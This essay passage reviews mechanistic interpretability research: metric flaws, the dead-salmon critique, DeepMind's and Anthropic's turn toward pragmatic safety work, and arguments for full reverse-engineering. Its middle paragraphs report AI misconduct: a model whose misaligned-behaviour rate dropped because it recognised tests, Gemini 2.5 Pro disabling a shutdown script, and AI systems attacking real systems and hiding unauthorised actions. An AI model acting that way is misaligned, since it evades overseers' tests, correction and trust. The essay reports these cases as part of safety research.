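Niels and Iván show in *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* that these definitions allow strange results. In one example, a model has three components that add 1, 1 and −1 to the metric, for a total score of 1. The whole model is faithful, complete and minimal, because removing any component changes the score. But the first component alone also passes all three tests, because it scores 1 and removing it leaves both the circuit and the model with 0. The two positive components together score 2 and fail the completeness test, but removing either one makes the circuit complete, even though it then contains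 less of the model.

An optimiser will exploit such gaps. According to Turner and colleagues, Drori replicated OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers and found that the circuits could be small and easy to interpret but unfaithful to the model's computation. Drori therefore warns against optimising only for low loss and small circuits.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares AI interpretability to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights.

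One proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state the alternative explanations, test the proposed one against them and report the uncertainty. This would catch many false discoveries, and software could do most of the calculations, but people would still have to think of the alternatives. Several explanations can also fit all the data equally well. Until someone finds a score that separates them, a person has to decide when an explanation is good enough for its purpose.

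### Two laboratories change course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains the decision. The team, which includes Arthur Conmy, who led the work on ACDC, now starts with a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

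The team's experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was one reason for the change. Nanda and colleagues had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few active features. Scores improved, but the team couldn't say what a lower error meant for understanding a model. They learned more from practical tests. They had expected classifiers built on a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they were mostly wrong. SAEs were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

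Simple methods had also solved important problems. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, its rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, partly because the model recognised the tests. When researchers subtracted a direction that represented this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simpler steering. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. DeepMind's researchers read the model's written reasoning and found, without tracing a circuit, that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once they told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied.

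Nanda and colleagues also doubt that findings from very small models, such as GPT-2 small, will carry over to the most capable ones. Much of the evidence on automated circuit discovery comes from GPT-2 small. They acknowledge that their own approach risks producing methods that fit the stand-in task without solving the real problem. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would score well on a test full of them but miss a careful liar.

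Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand models' mechanisms, but now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the urgency is that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading that reasoning may reveal less. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions, and investigators want to know why.

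Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activations into text looks more feasible. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translations, though Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence. The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

### The case for continuing

Neither laboratory has shown that full reverse-engineering is impossible. Nanda and colleagues say that it might work with more time and that some researchers should keep trying, though they disagree about how many. One commenter on their post argued that nobody can plan the most important discoveries around a practical benefit, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. The team's answer is that too many researchers already choose problems out of curiosity, so the next researcher should probably choose something practical.

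*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods on a practical score, the work that survives will be whatever raises the score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. Tools that translate activations into text illustrate the risk, because they can describe thoughts the model never had, and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence. This is a serious problem when such a tool is used as a monitor, and a mechanistic account would be one way to check the tool's output.

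Cammarata, who thinks most neurons are easy to interpret, is more optimistic about reverse-engineering and proposes having agents run experiments on neurons at scale. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in this work during talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. His interest is a commercial signal and doesn't show that most neurons are easy to interpret. If they are, choosing units would be easier, but researchers would still need a way to test whether an explanation is complete.

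A complete account of a model would be especially valuable for ruling out a dangerous behaviour, which behavioural tests cannot do. But an account that covers 90% of the model gives little assurance, since the behaviour could depend on the other 10%. Because much of the benefit would come only near the end of the work, full reverse-engineering is a poor choice for a team that needs results within 18 months, but more reasonable for researchers who can wait.
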